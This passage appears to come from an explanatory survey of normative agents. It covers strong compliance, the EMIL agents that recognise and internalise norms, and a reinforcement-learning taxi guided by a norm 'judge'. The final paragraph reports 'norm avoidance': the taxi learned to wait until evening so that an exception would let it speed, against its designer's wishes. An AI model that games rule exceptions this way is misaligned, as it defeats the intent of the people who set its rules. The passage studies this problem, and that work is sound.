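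An agent that stops in this way still counts as *weakly* compliant. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues think this is too lenient. In their example, a care-home robot is wanted by the family to leave the patient's room as soon as they come in, and by the doctor to hold a device as soon as asked. If both happen at once and the robot stops, it fails both the family and the doctor. *Strong* compliance therefore requires every step of an endless run to satisfy the norms, including any step at which the agent stops.

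They show that an agent that strongly complies with a set of norms exists exactly when the norms are satisfiable together with some basic constraints, such as that an agent does only one thing at a time. If one norm requires an action at every moment and another always forbids it, no agent can comply with both, whatever its design. When the norms and constraints are satisfiable together, the theorem guarantees only that some agent strongly complies, because it allows any choice of the agent's abilities and starting point. A particular driver may still be unable to comply with consistent norms, for example because the car's engine is dead.

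For a given agent, a second theorem locates the problem. The agent strongly complies exactly when it never reaches a state in which every way forward is in conflict. A conflict means that the norms require an action the agent can't perform, require and forbid the same action, or require two actions at once. Some sets of norms are safe for this reason:

- Norms that only forbid actions. The agent can always wait.
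- Norms that require an action only when the agent can perform it, and never require two at the same time.
- Norms of the form "do this before that". An agent can keep these by putting off both actions forever, much like the smoker who will stop some day.

The method checks only one step ahead, which reduces computation but can lead an agent into conflicting obligations. For example, a driver who accepts a long delivery at five to ten violates nothing at that moment, but at ten the city requires the van to leave and the depot requires it to stay. If the driver had thought further ahead, he would have refused the delivery.

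### Agents that detect norms

Among the programs that researchers have run, EMIL-A is probably the most similar to the 1998 rules. It is named after "Emergence in the Loop", a European project on how norms arise in artificial societies, and Conte was one of the researchers behind it. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) lists four modules, for recognition, adoption, compliance and enforcement. "Adoption" here means tracking a norm's salience, which is how prominent the norm seems to be in the group, rather than forming a normative goal.

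The project's simulations tested recognition by comparing a population of agents that had the recognition module with one of "social conformers", which only imitated others, to see whether each settled on a single behaviour. When agents moved from one social setting to another, only the population with the module settled on one in a stable way. Andrighetto and Cecconi (2013), in *Hunting for norms in unpredictable societies*, applied EMIL-A to a highly fragmented society, where cultural or material barriers hinder the spread of beliefs and behaviour.

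This behavioural evidence supports putting a belief between what others do and what the agent does, as the 1998 paper does. A likely explanation is that agents with normative beliefs keep them when they move to a new setting, while imitators start copying whoever is there. But a population can also settle on a norm that nobody issued, so convergence does not show that the agents recognised norms correctly. The evidence also does not test rule (12), because the two populations differed in how they learned what to do, not in what they hoped to gain.

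Other EMIL programs are closer to demonstrations. *Simulating Normative Behaviour And Norm Formation Processes* (2009) turns the project's theory into software and applies it to simulated traffic, where participants have to find rules that prevent collisions. In *Simulating Collaborative Writing*, agents write a shared encyclopaedia and criticise one another for misspellings, duplicate entries and plagiarism. Under certain conditions, they stop the behaviour that others criticise.

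Criado and colleagues criticise EMIL for producing agents that obey every norm they recognise "blindly", without considering their own motivations. If they are right, this would remove the autonomy postulate entirely. In a later version of the theory, agents decide whether to obey.

### From fear to habit

*Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010) makes a normative goal last only as long as the agent believes in the norm, as in the repaired rule (12). Usually such a goal also depends on an expected sanction or on other people's approval, and the agent weighs advantages and disadvantages before it decides. Once the agent has internalised the norm, the goal depends only on the normative belief.

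With s for "x expects a sanction for disobeying", the change is:

- before: N-GOALx(OBTx(q)|BELx(OyX(q)) ∧ s)
- after: N-GOALx(OBTx(q)|BELx(OyX(q)))

This step is missing from the 1998 rules. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest several factors that favour it, including two that lead agents to comply for rather different reasons. An agent may discover that obeying has an unexpected advantage, as when someone stops smoking and finds that food tastes better. It then has an ordinary goal, which it would keep even if the norm were repealed. Or an agent may repeat the same calculation many times, always get the same result, and stop calculating to save time.

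A driver who obeys a rule out of habit is hard to tell from one who obeys out of duty. If the city stops issuing fines but keeps the rule, both still leave by ten. But the first driver formed the habit out of fear and keeps it only because nothing has prompted them to reconsider whether obeying is worthwhile. Andrighetto and colleagues want their agents to be able to regain control of such habits, for example when a police officer waves a driver through a red light.

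Andrighetto and colleagues' agent, EMIL-I-A, adds internalisation to EMIL-A. To test it, they had agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, a game in which each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some agents start with a norm of cooperation and punish those who defect. The researchers compared different normative architectures, followed the phases an agent goes through as it internalises the norm, and checked whether cooperation emerged and lasted. They call the simulation a proof of concept and report satisfactory results for maintaining cooperation.

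The mechanism can sustain cooperation in a simple game, but this is weak evidence about how people internalise norms. In the model, frequent and severe punishment is one of the cues that make a norm salient, and the more salient a norm is, the more deeply the agent internalises it. Punishment therefore promotes internalisation in the model, but in people it can also hinder it.

### Rewards instead of goals

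In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) adds a "judge" to such an agent to decide at each step whether the agent has violated a norm. The judge contains a model of each stakeholder, such as the police or a taxi company, and these models supply arguments about whether the norm applies.

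Suppose an autonomous taxi stops on the road, which is forbidden. The taxi company's model has an exception that lets taxis stop briefly for customers, but in the police model this exception doesn't hold if there is a car park nearby. If there is one, the prohibition stands and the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

The agent learns two estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations, and then picks the one with the highest reward. Alcaraz illustrates the choice with a taxi that has a customer waiting, a speed limit of 50 km/h and a car park nearby:

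| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives to the car park at 50. Alcaraz keeps the two estimates separate because, if each violation only reduced the reward by a fixed amount, a large enough reward could always make a violation worthwhile.

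The experiments used a taxi on a ten-by-ten grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road. The taxi trained for two million steps. Alcaraz then watched a separate run in which the taxi followed what it had learned.

- In the basic version, the taxi reached a reward of 77. The most it could have earned without a violation was 79.
- A version with different rewards had an optimum of 140.5, and the taxi reached it without a violation.
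- In another, a simulated human sometimes enforced the speed limit even where an exception would have applied. The taxi learned to obey in those cases too.
- The last version offered a short cut over the pavement. The strict agent did not take it. A variant that tolerates one violation did, and earned more.

These results show that the design works on a small grid with three norms. Both agents in the comparison use the same judge, so the experiments don't measure how much the judge improves on a simpler way of penalising violations.

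The taxi keeps very little of the 1998 logic. It estimates how many violations an action will lead to, but it has no belief that a norm exists and no goal of fulfilling one. A designer can even remove the judge after training. An operator can switch a known norm on or off if the training included such switches, but the taxi would have to train again to follow a new norm.

In the version with an optimum of 140.5, the taxi also learned to wait for the evening before picking up its passenger, which its designer had not wanted. Waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening counted as late and was allowed to speed. Alcaraz calls this behaviour norm avoidance. It violates no norm, and the formula O(q|c) does not distinguish an agent that happens to meet an exception from one that arranges to. A later chapter of the thesis proposes ways to discourage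 the behaviour and tests them in small artificial environments, some of which also offer the agent a fully compliant route to its goal.
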